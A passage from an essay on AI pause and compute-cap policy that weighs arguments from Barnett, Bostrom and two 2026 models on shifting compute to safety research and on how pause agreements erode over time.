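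Barnett thinks a pause would teach people very little. Aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and he expects AI to follow the same path. This is a better argument against a rollback than against a freeze, because under a freeze hundreds of millions of people would keep using existing models and reporting their faults. But a freeze would stop developers from discovering the faults of larger models.

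Some of a cap's safety benefit might also be available without one. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a laboratory that approaches superhuman AI over 18 months and moves computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on. Customers give up about two months of service. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower, with no delay to any capability. Gan built the scenario from risk judgments, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. But if measures like this work at all, the benefit of a cap should include only the risk it removes beyond them.

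A long cap may also become harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper, models a pause in which a lagging country needs 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start, but only 5.7 months after both sides have complied for two years. That would presumably leave less time to respond if one side cheated. In the model, a review could still support the agreement only until about month 19, or month 25 with matched safety research. A ten-year cap would run far past either date. However, the model assumes a short race to superhuman AI and growing stocks of chips, and a hardwired pause would stop the growth in training chips.

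Under MIRI's rules, stocks of chips could keep growing inside inspected facilities. If the cap then ended suddenly, companies could train far larger models than anyone had tested, using methods improved over ten years. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, along with governments exempting their militaries and a temporary halt becoming permanent. Raising the limit in steps would reduce the danger of a sudden jump and let researchers test each new size of model before permitting the next.
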